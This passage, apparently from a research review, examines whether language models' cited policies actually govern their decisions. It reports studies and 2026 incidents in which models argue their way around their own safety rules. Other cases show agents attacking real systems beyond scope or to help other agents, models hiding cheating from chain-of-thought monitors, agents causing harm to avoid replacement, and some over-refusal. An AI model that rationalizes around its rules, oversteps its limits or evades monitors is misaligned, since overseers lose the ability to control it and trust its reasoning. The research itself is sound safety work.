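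None of these studies reversed a rule while keeping the old citation in the reasoning, as in the earlier privacy clause example. Guard models that reason before giving a verdict would suit that experiment well because their policy is in the prompt.

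## Can a model cite a rule and still argue its way around it?

Applying a rule includes deciding whether it covers the case, so a model can cite the right rule and then conclude that it doesn't apply. Often that conclusion is correct. A clause against giving out customers' home addresses, for example, doesn't cover a shop's address. But a model already inclined to help might decide that a street and house number without a town don't count as an address. That would be motivated reasoning, even though the transcript would show the model consulting its policy.

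One sign of motivated reasoning is that a model accepts an argument only when it leads to the outcome the model favours. A fair reading of a rule should not depend on which outcome the model prefers. Researchers can test for this by training a model to have a preference, giving it a rule that conflicts with that preference, and seeing how it interprets the rule.

### Training a model against its later instructions

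Howe and Carroll did this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before answering, and rewarded a different tendency in each of five settings: complying with harmful requests, choosing the safer of two options, choosing the riskier one, taking an immediate payoff, and waiting for a larger one.

They then tested the models with a constitution in the system prompt that called for the opposite of what training had rewarded, such as one favouring risk for a model rewarded for caution. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the constitution less and less in all five settings, and a judge model rated their reasoning as increasingly motivated. In one transcript, the model decided that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. In another, the constitution called for long-term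 benefit, but the model took the immediate payoff and dismissed the later one with "I may not even need it in a year".

The settings with opposite rewards are the most revealing. Models trained to prefer caution and models trained to prefer risk faced the same choices, and each argued against its constitution and in favor of the preference it had learned. Because their arguments ran in opposite directions, the merits of the options can't explain both.

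To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 examples from one setting on the same five-point scale. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 out of 1 when the scale was split into mostly genuine and mostly motivated reasoning.

The prompt may have encouraged some of the rationalization. Outside the harmful-request setting, Howe and Carroll asked the model to state the answer it thought was right before working through the constitution. Models complied more under a stricter prompt with instructions to follow the constitution from the start, but in most settings their compliance still fell over training. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, with about 60 test examples per setting.

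### Rewarding a model for breaking rules it has learned

Howe and Carroll's models saw the constitution only in the prompt, after training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) instead trained the constitution into gpt-oss-20b first. They taught it five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses, and favour America. They included the last two because the model had no such preferences beforehand, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

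The teaching resembled deliberative alignment, with an added first stage in which the model trained on documents about the constitution.

Khursheed and colleagues then applied a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests appeared in a particular style. The same requests in plain form still earned a penalty if the model answered them. The graders never saw the reasoning. For comparison, the original gpt-oss-20b, which had never learned the constitution, went through the same final round. On new requests in the rewarded style, the share that received a seriously harmful answer rose as follows:

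| Model | Before | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Models taught a constitution | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85% to 91% |

Learning the constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it. When Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding the constitution on the other prompts, the models taught a constitution still reached 65%.

The reasoning changed along with the answers. By the end, the models taught a constitution preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply. The original gpt-oss-20b did this for only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification, treating the request as an ordinary problem to solve. In the example that gives the paper its title, a model reasoned that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Another model, asked about using stolen credit cards, cited its rule against serious harm and then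 wrote, "It's non-lethal crime".

These are poor readings of the rule. The constitution says that a harmful request "stays harmful however it is phrased or presented", which covers this kind of disguise. The models also refused nearly all harmful requests in plain form. A shiv is just as small in a plain request, so a model that sincerely read the rule that way would have answered both versions.

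Part of the gap between 92% and 34% may be a habit of mentioning rules. The constitution training included examples of reasoning that discussed the rules, so we would expect these models to do the same before any answer, harmful or not. In about 86% of their most harmful answers, their reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. But habit doesn't explain why, among the answers where the reasoning did raise the issue, the models taught a constitution narrowed the rule to exclude the request 72% of the time, compared with 25% for the original model. A second judge model from another developer largely agreed with these labels.

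Khursheed and colleagues also trained a version on a constitution without the harm rule, which is close to a rule-change test for a rule learned in training. Deleting the rule made almost no difference. Before the final round, this version gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the disguised requests, like the version with the rule. Halfway through the final round, it gave them to 59%, while the versions with the rule averaged between 55% and 64%. This is probably because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b on its own safety policy, so the model still had a rule against harm after the clause was deleted. Even so, the clause that the other models cited and then argued around may have had little influence on their refusals.

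Khursheed and colleagues tried reminding the models of the constitution halfway through the final round. They either put the whole constitution in the prompt with an instruction to consider the relevant parts, or began the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution. Both reminders reduced harmful answers somewhat, but most of the effect of the reward remained.

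Comparing the reminder in the reasoning with a control sentence that only restated the problem gives a rough measure of how much a reference to the rules affects the answer. The researchers began the reasoning with each in turn, across 3,458 pairs of a request and a model, and the outcome differed in 677. In 524 of these, the model refused after the reminder and answered after the control, and in the other 153 it did the opposite. The reminder therefore raised the refusal rate by about 11 percentage points. Text about the constitution had some causal influence on the answer, but usually the model began by consulting its rules and then answered anyway.

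All of these results come from one model with 20 billion parameters, and Khursheed and colleagues call the reward scheme very contrived. The scheme rewarded the forbidden behaviour openly and often, which few developers would do on purpose.

### Different reasons, similar behaviour

The study also tested whether it matters why a model follows its rules. Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution. The first listed the rules without giving reasons. The second presented the rules as binding because the constitution assigns them. The third derived all the other rules from loyalty to America. In that version, the reason to avoid harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

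After learning its constitution, each model almost always preferred the listed cheeses and American companies. When the researchers asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, the model with the American value cited benefits to America, and the model with bare rules mostly gave other reasons, such as the cheese's mild taste.

Once the researchers rewarded harmful answers, the three models gave them at similar rates despite these differences. They also argued around the harm rule about as often and in similar ways. In one variant of the reward scheme, the model with assigned rules did better than the other two, but not in other settings. None of the three consistently did better on tests of misalignment or at keeping its original preferences.

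A model can therefore give a consistent explanation of its choices that is little help in predicting how it will behave under pressure. In this case, training taught the explanations directly. Two of the constitutions specified how to answer "why" questions, and the judge rewarded answers that gave the specified reason. A model could learn to give that reason without its choices depending on it.

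Some evidence suggests that the cheese choices did not depend on loyalty to America. In a control experiment that rewarded only harmless answers, the models with assigned rules and those with the American value both still chose the listed cheeses at least 90% of the time, but their preference for American companies ended anywhere from 19% to 89%. If the preference for American cheeses had rested on loyalty to America, we would expect the two preferences to weaken together. This evidence is indirect, because choosing between companies is only one way to express that loyalty.

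The constitutions also suggest a more direct test. Under the version based on the American value, the model should like a disliked cheese more if its production moved to Wisconsin. Under the version with assigned rules, where the cheese is made should make no difference. Researchers could tell both models about the move and ask for their preference again. If only the first model changed its answer, the value it cites in its explanation would be one that does influence its choices.

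### Policy misuse and rules with reasons

Other experiments suggest that reasons matter a lot. In the study of model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues measured policy misuse, the reinterpretation of rules to justify harm, under three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one added many detailed subrules, and one explained the values behind each rule. The versions with subrules and with explanations were equally long. They trained two models with 32 billion parameters on each, and tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have an opportunity to prevent it by causing harm. The rates of policy misuse were:

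| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explained values | 2% | 0% |

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar benefit in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases where an AI declines to take an unethical shortcut lowered its rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The examples contained no hidden reasoning, so these explanations were in the visible answer.

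The studies conflict less than they appear to, because they put the models under different kinds of pressure. Li and colleagues placed their models in an unfamiliar situation and observed how the models extended what they had learned, without ever rewarding them for breaking the rules. An explanation can help there, because the model can use a rule's purpose to decide cases that the wording doesn't settle. Khursheed and colleagues repeatedly and directly rewarded violations. An explanation gives a model better grounds for following a rule, but it doesn't change which answers earn the reward.

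The explanations also differed in quality. Li and colleagues' specification covered the temptations the test would present, including the way fear of termination can distort judgment. Khursheed and colleagues' American value supports the harm rule only indirectly, through the reputation of American AI. A person who avoided helping with violence only to protect an industry's reputation might also drop the rule fairly easily. Khursheed and colleagues chose this value as a test case and don't recommend it, so their result doesn't show that better reasons would fail too.

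Khursheed and colleagues ran a modified version of the same agent test before the final round of training. The model with the American value took harmful actions in 3.7% of samples, compared with 6.5% for bare rules and 9.6% for assigned rules. This is the direction Li and colleagues would predict. But the original gpt-oss-20b took harmful actions in only 2.4% of samples. The researchers also trained each constitution into the model only once, so the differences could come from chance variation in training.

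Both additions to the specification also reduced misaligned behaviour overall, so policy misuse may have fallen simply because the models had fewer harmful actions to justify. Researchers could test this by counting policy misuse only among runs that ended in harm.

A model can also use one rule to get around another. After training that rewarded harmful answers, one of Khursheed and colleagues' models was asked to send confidential documents to an outside address. It reasoned, "Must consider rule 4: serve American interests", and complied. The citation was roughly accurate, since the constitution did favour America, but the harm rule should have decided the case.

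### Limits that agents noted and passed

Two incidents in 2026 involved much stronger models. During a test of hacking skills in July, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined to help other agents, though the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

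Anthropic reported that several Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that accidentally had internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong against a real system, then decided that the system was probably simulated.

The OpenAI agents seem to have accepted that the limit applied but ignored it. Mythos 5 instead disputed the facts that would have made the limit apply.

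Anthropic found signs that this judgment was biased. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as coming from real systems after only 1% of its actions, and described it as part of the simulation after 72%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly, and the model's instructions during the incident said it had no internet access.

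### When the argument persuades the monitor

An argument that a rule doesn't apply can also mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll asked the original Llama 3 8B to judge whether answers followed the constitution, once with only the answer and once with both the answer and the reasoning. In some cases, the model caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. The number of these cases rose over training in all five settings.

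Some of the rise is unsurprising because the trained models broke the constitution more often as training went on, which gave the monitor more violations to misjudge. The count also includes only changes toward approval, and a small monitor probably changes some verdicts at random. With a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reasoning caused at most two such errors in about 60 cases, and the number didn't rise over training.

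Anthropic's investigation shows that a frontier model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. The same kind of monitor caught the other incidents, and Anthropic's monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Howe and Carroll's stronger monitor was far more capable than the model it checked, and that gap may matter more than the monitor's absolute ability.

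A monitor can miss a violation because it is hard to spot, even if the model's reasoning hasn't persuaded the monitor. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. On one benchmark, three Claude monitors caught fewer of the cheats by the models taught a constitution than of those by the original gpt-oss-20b. But hiding the reasoning made no difference to the two stronger monitors. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, all three monitors caught both groups about equally often. The models taught a constitution had mostly cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

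### Is the argument an idle excuse or a necessary permission?

Khursheed and colleagues' 92% measures how often an argument came before a harmful answer, not whether the argument helped produce it. The argument may have had no effect. The final round of training could have made the model comply whenever it recognised the rewarded style, while earlier training left it with a habit of discussing the rules. When a model with that habit is about to comply, it will naturally write that the rules allow it to. Models can produce such justifications, since they also defend decisions that researchers have imposed on them by steering.

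The model may instead check its rules and refuse unless it finds an argument for an exception. Early in the final round, only the rollouts in which it found one would then have led to a harmful answer and earned the reward, so reinforcement learning would have strengthened the search for exceptions.

The original gpt-oss-20b became about as harmful while arguing around its rules much less often, so a model doesn't always need such arguments to become harmful, though one that has learned to consult a constitution might. The reminder's net effect of about 11 percentage points suggests that consulting the constitution sometimes stops the model.

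Part of the difficulty is that the judge labelled the reasoning only before harmful answers. Suppose 100 rollouts produce 90 harmful answers, 83 with an argument and 7 without. If none of the 10 refusals contained an argument, then every rollout with an argument ended in harm, compared with 7 of the 17 without one. If 9 of the 10 refusals contained one, then 83 of the 92 rollouts with an argument ended in harm (about 90%), compared with 7 of the 8 without one (about 88%), and the argument would barely predict the outcome. Labelling the reasoning before refusals as well would be an easy first step.

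Anthropic's experiments come closer to a causal test because the researchers edited the transcripts to undermine the stated justification, then reran the models from that point to see whether they would continue.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's system, believing that the exercise authorised it to. In reruns of the original transcript, it acted against the system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, which makes sense because the model already believed it was. A notice on the system forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the user lowered it to zero. The model's belief that it was authorised therefore seems to have enabled the attack. However, the notice was also a new instruction, which might have deterred the model whatever it had believed before.

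Mythos 5 responded differently. Just before it committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the system was real raised how often it said the system was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it continued about 45% of the time either way, which suggests that its claim that the system was simulated had little effect on its decision. Yet when an edited output stated that the system was on the public internet, the model never followed its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Perhaps the model needed only the possibility of a simulation to continue, in which case even a very weak argument was enough for it to treat the plan as permitted.

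The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Restating a rule can evidently have a strong effect that fades as the model keeps working. Khursheed and colleagues' reminders had much less effect, presumably because their models had been rewarded for breaking the rule.

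In the third incident that Anthropic studied closely, an internal research model had been attacking systems it took to be simulated, and the researchers edited its reasoning. When they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off within ten actions in every run. It did so in 14% of runs after a neutral opening and in none after a statement that the environment was simulated. The statements about the environment clearly affected what the model did, but the researchers wrote them, and the model's own doubts might have had less effect.

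Nobody seems to have run equivalent tests on arguments about what a rule covers. Khursheed and colleagues' models would be good subjects, since they argue around a known rule in most of their harmful answers. Researchers could run the resampling experiment proposed for policy citations on the sentences that excuse the request. They would have to exclude every kind of excuse, because a model that can't call the weapon small may call the question hypothetical instead. If harmful answers then became much rarer, the model would need some excuse to give them. If they stayed about as common, the excuses would have little effect on its decisions.

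Researchers could also copy an argument from a harmful answer into the reasoning of an earlier version of the model, from before the final round of training, which refused nearly every request. If that version complied, the argument would be enough to get around the rule even without a reward for doing so. If it still refused, the argument would at most work in combination with what the model later learned from the reward.

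A variant of this test needs only one model. After the final round, the models still refuse some plainly worded requests that they answer when the wording matches the rewarded style. Researchers could insert the model's own argument about the small weapon into its reasoning about the plain version. If that argument leads the model to comply, some of those refusals should turn into harmful answers. If the model still refuses every time, the style of the request probably determines the answer.

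## Can training make cited rules govern decisions?

Models that learn to cite a policy can still break it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied this in small models. They followed the deliberative alignment recipe, except that a separate, stronger teacher model wrote the examples of policy reasoning that each student model learned from. They paired each of seven teachers (up to 70 billion parameters) with each of six students (0.5 to 14 billion), for 42 combinations.

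The training did make the students safer. When another model repeatedly reworded harmful requests to get past refusals, the student Qwen 2.5 7B complied 18% of the time, down from 68% before the training. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%. The remaining harmful answers still tended to come with reasoning. But when Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses per request, many of the requests that had produced a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time.

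To trace the harmful answers, they compared the student's activations h at the last token of a response with those of the same model before the training:

similarity = (h_student · h_original) / (‖h_student‖ ‖h_original‖).

Harmful responses tended to score higher. Picking the least similar of the eight responses lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% after a further round of reinforcement learning. Picking the response the student was most certain of made attacks succeed more often.

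Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour survives from the original model. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. A refusal that draws on the new training should differ from the original model's output regardless of its cause, and they did not change a policy or edit any reasoning. If they are right, the students learned to write policy reasoning without fully replacing their earlier dispositions, and a remedy would have to make the decision depend on the rule.

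### Rewarding a match between reasons and behaviour

One remedy is to reward a model when its reasoning affects its decision. Mendi and Bent tried this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The reward was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep),

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision when the reasoning stops partway.

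The bonus didn't measurably improve the model's F1 score, which was 0.549 with the bonus, 0.520 when the reward covered accuracy alone, and 0.536 with no extra training. Repeated runs with the same reward differed by more than these scores did. The dependence that the bonus rewarded didn't increase either.

Mendi and Bent attribute this to a disruption of the format when the reasoning is cut short, which they say is enough to push the model toward speaking. A model can therefore earn the bonus if its decision depends on whether a block of reasoning is present, whatever the block contains. It could also earn the bonus by arguing for the wrong action first and then reversing itself. Comparing the real reasoning with filler of the same length during training would at least close the first loophole, but Mendi and Bent made that comparison only when testing the model.

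The stated reasons did improve, so someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the training had worked. The share that named the right kind of help rose from 38% to 43% with the accuracy reward and to 47% with the bonus.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) instead reward an explanation for predicting what the model does. They ask Llama 3.1 8B how it handles a category of request, such as requests for hate speech, and in a separate conversation give it a request from that category. A panel of AI judges, each assigned a different ethical theory, scores whether the response follows the stated rule. Training can then adjust the explanation, the behaviour or both.

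To test the explanations, Pres and colleagues had Gemini write new requests that the model would refuse if its explanation was accurate. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training that adjusted only the explanations. It also answered nearly all the requests that it would be expected to answer based on its explanation. Training that adjusted the behaviour instead of the explanations lowered the rate of successful attacks on a standard benchmark from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%.

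Training a model's explanations only teaches it to describe what it already does, so the rules it states become more accurate but don't start to govern its decisions. Pres and colleagues accept this. By their standard, if a model refuses only requests containing the word "bomb", a good explanation states that rule. An auditor would learn more from that explanation than from one that cites a sensible rule with no effect on the decision.

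Training the behaviour comes closer to making a rule govern decisions, since it pushes responses toward what the model has stated. But a comparison model did slightly better on the test with Gemini's requests, even though the judge used to train it never saw a stated rule, so the stated rule may have added little. The model also stated the rule in a separate conversation, so that statement couldn't cause a particular refusal the way a citation in the chain of thought might.

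In early attempts, models often used the same principle, "be safe", for every situation, and that principle fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues prevented this with more structured questions and extra rewards. They had more trouble with Qwen3-8B, which refused so rarely that a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

### Training on altered policies

Another approach makes the rule necessary for a correct answer and leaves the reasoning alone. One way is to train a guard on matched pairs of policies, since a guard that ignores the policy gets half of the verdicts wrong. Song and colleagues trained their image guard on 1,908 such pairs. They kept the training policies out of the test so that the guard couldn't succeed by memorising a verdict for each policy.

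In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) did something similar with records of AI agents' actions. In some examples they changed a policy's permissions, thresholds or exceptions and kept the record fixed, and in others they changed the record and kept the policy fixed. They also reordered and renamed the rules so that a label such as "rule 3" had no constant meaning. After training on 10,939 examples, their 8-billion-parameter guard model judged 89.5% of the cases in their own test correctly and named exactly the right set of violated rules in 77.1%.

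The skill carried over only partly to other policies. On the test that came with DynaGuard, the earlier guard for custom policies, AdaGuard scored 76.8% and DynaGuard scored 80.1%. DynaGuard scored 64.1% on Feng and colleagues' test. Each guard did better on the test built like its own training data.

Feng and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate the effect of the altered policies. For their main results, they also scored examples individually rather than in matched pairs, so the results don't show how often a verdict changed correctly when only the policy changed. The guard writes an analysis before its verdict, but the reward did not depend on whether that analysis was accurate.

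Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) also used edited rules, for instance by adding an exemption and then relabelling the case. It was 74% accurate under changing rules, compared with 65% for an untrained model of similar design. SingGuard can give a quick verdict before it reasons, and its developers worried that this would anchor the reasoning. They excluded the first verdict from the reinforcement learning update to weaken the effect. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that ten frontier models and five configurable guards were still unreliable when rules depended on one another or introduced new concepts.

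### Paying for reasoning that corrects a verdict

A different guard, also called AdaGuard, comes from the bank Capital One. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, switched the reasoning off instead of altering the rule. Whenever the guard chose to reason about a policy, they also sampled its verdict on the same case without reasoning, and set the reward by comparing the two:

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
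|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 on hard cases, 0.8 on easy ones |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

Mendi and Bent gave a bonus for reasoning that changed a decision, as long as the final decision was right. Their reward also penalised reasoning that turned a right verdict wrong. When a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model used reasoning near the end of training, the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and turned a right one wrong in about 17%. Some of these changes probably happened by chance, because the two verdicts in each case were separate random samples.

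Without the comparison in its reward, the guard soon reasoned about nearly every policy. With it, the guard reasoned about 25% of them and had an F1 of 78.1. Adding a judge that graded the quality of the reasoning raised these figures to 37% and 80.0. All four versions of the guard, trained with different parts of the reward, scored within two points of one another, so the comparison mainly taught the guard when reasoning was worth the time.

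Turning on reasoning helped most on hard cases, where a second small model's F1 rose from 21.8 to 44.9. This fits the idea that a model needs written reasoning to apply complicated rules, but Kazemi Rad and colleagues didn't test which sentences of the reasoning the model needed.

### Giving reasons without the refusal

Developers can also change the examples that a model imitates. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical safety responses into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on versions of the same 256 safety examples mixed with ordinary instructions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests answered was:

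| Training responses | Harmful requests (two test sets) | Harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% |
| Refusal and reason | 2% and 2% | 39% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% |

The model trained on refusals with reasons even declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Leaving out the refusal prevented many such mistakes but led to a few more harmful answers on one test set. Reasons that named the requested action led to answers for 80% of the harmless requests, compared with 66% for generic reasons.

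In a further experiment, Kim and Kim kept the stock refusal only in training examples whose request contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%, while its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. The model had come to associate refusal with the word itself, as might have happened with "cops" in the o1 example. The wording of the refusal was only part of the problem, since opening every reason with "Thank you for asking!" also lowered the share of harmless requests answered, from 71% to 44%.

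A stock citation such as "the policy forbids this" might become attached to alarming words in the same way, especially if it always appears in the same place. Explaining how the policy applies to each request might help prevent that. But Kim and Kim studied final answers instead of chains of thought, and the reasons they used didn't come from a specification. Their experiments show that giving reasons in training changes what a model refuses, but they don't show whether the reason in a particular response caused the refusal.

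### Deciding before the reasoning begins

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, take the opposite approach and train models to decide, before reasoning, whether to refuse. They did this because they found that distilled DeepSeek models resisted harmful requests well with reasoning turned off and poorly with it on.

Their method, PreSafe, starts with a safe model, which can be the model being fine-tuned with its reasoning turned off. They record which requests the safe model refuses and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. The classifier then estimates the probability of refusal for each request in a larger set. During fine-tuning, a temporary layer predicts these probabilities from the model's activations, averaged across the whole prompt, and training adjusts the model to make the predictions more accurate. The same training also teaches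 the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and reason through harmless ones.

In six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, PreSafe cut the success rate of attacks that reworded harmful requests from 44–69% to at most 3.7%. On a separate set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 26–67% to 3–7%. Chen and colleagues report that the models performed about as well on mathematics and science as they had before.

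PreSafe also prevents a model from arguing its way around a rule, because a model that refuses at once writes no argument. Since reasoning plays no role in those refusals, the model cites no clause to rationalize them, but an auditor also has no reasoning to check.

A rule could still govern such a decision if it had shaped the refusals that the classifier learned from. But PreSafe passes on only how likely a refusal is, not the rule behind it. Developers who changed a clause would have to collect new decisions and retrain the model, whereas a guard that reads its policy needs only the new text. Kim and Kim's results suggest another risk, since PreSafe teaches models to open with a refusal. Its 3,000 harmless training requests may limit false refusals.

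The finding behind PreSafe is also evidence that reasoning affects these models' decisions, though for the worse. Those models were not trained to reason about a policy, so the finding may not apply to models that were, such as gpt-oss-20b.

### The dilemma over supervising the reasoning

If developers reward only answers, nothing in training stops a model from citing rules that played no part in its decisions. Rewarding the reasoning as well may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is accurate. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training made the model behave better, but with more of it, the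 model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention.

OpenAI found no clear sign of this after its grading accidents, so the harm may depend on how strong the pressure is and how long it lasts.

Some researchers now deliberately reward models' reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often a model's reasoning and answer disagreed about safety. On one set of harmful requests, the two disagreed in 26% of a distilled 14-billion-parameter model's responses and in none of gpt-oss-20b's. Zhou and colleagues blame rewards that cover only answers. However, deliberative alignment also hides the reasoning from the grader during reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss-20b, which was trained this way, was the most consistent of the five models in the study.

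They also forced models to begin their reasoning with text that led toward compliance. The share of Gemma 4 8B's reasoning that counted as safe fell from 89% to 52%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99% to 97%. So most of its refusals didn't depend on safe reasoning, though the model may have partly disregarded the forced opening because it differed from what the model would have written.

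Their remedy, SARA, rewards safe reasoning along with safe answers, and they report that it greatly reduces the disagreements. But they count reasoning as safe if a single sentence recognises the harm and uses it to refuse or redirect. Training on that measure comes close to rewarding the model for citing a rule. The model could learn to add such a sentence to refusals it would have made anyway, and the disagreement rate would still fall.

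In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) address a similar mismatch in guard models, which sometimes identify a risk in their reasoning and then label the content safe. They had a teacher model write reasoning that applied the policy, kept the examples in which the verdict followed from the reasoning, and trained a guard on them. They also adjusted the guard's attention heads to connect the reasoning more closely to the verdict. However, the teacher had the correct verdict before it wrote anything, so its reasoning was post hoc by design. Mendi and Bent excluded such examples from their fine-tuning for that reason.

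A grader that reads only the text cannot fully solve this problem. However much weight it gives the reasoning, it will give two models the same reward if they write the same words, even if citing the rule caused only one of them to refuse. To reward one model more than the other, developers have to rerun the case with something changed.

Training on altered policies can make a model's verdicts depend on the rules without grading its reasoning. It rewards correct answers under different rules, so it doesn't directly reward reasoning that only sounds as if it follows them. However, a rule can come to govern the verdict while the sentence citing it has no effect. The method is also easiest to use when the rule is in the prompt, which excludes policies that a model has to recall from training.

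### Which methods researchers have tested by intervention

The evidence for these methods differs in what the researchers changed:

| Method | What the researchers changed | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reasoning learned from a teacher (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Which of eight responses they kept | Whether the rule or the reasoning affects the decision |
| Bonus for dependence on reasoning (Mendi and Bent) | The reasoning, with filler as a control | Whether a bonus that uses the filler control would work |
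| Explanations that predict behaviour (Pres and colleagues) | The request | Whether changing the stated rule changes the behaviour |
| Matched pairs of policies (Song and colleagues) | The policy, with the image fixed | Whether the citing sentence matters |
| Reward for correcting a verdict (Kazemi Rad and colleagues) | Whether the guard reasoned | Whether the rule or a particular sentence matters |
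| Reasons without refusals (Kim and Kim) | The training examples | Whether the reason in a response affects that response |
| Early safety decisions (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the model reasoned, before PreSafe training | Whether a rule shapes the early decision |
| Rewards for safe reasoning (Zhou and colleagues) | The opening of the reasoning | Whether the rewarded sentences affect the answer |

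ConsisGuard's measure of consistency relies on judges that read the reasoning and the verdict, so it assesses only how well the two fit together.

Developers could combine altered policies with deliberative alignment. The teacher model would write examples under several versions of a clause, and the student model would keep the current version in its prompt instead of memorizing one. Researchers could then reverse the clause on new requests and, in a separate test, resample the sentence that cites it. If reversing the clause changed the decisions but resampling the sentence did not, the training would have made the rule govern the decisions without giving the citation any role.
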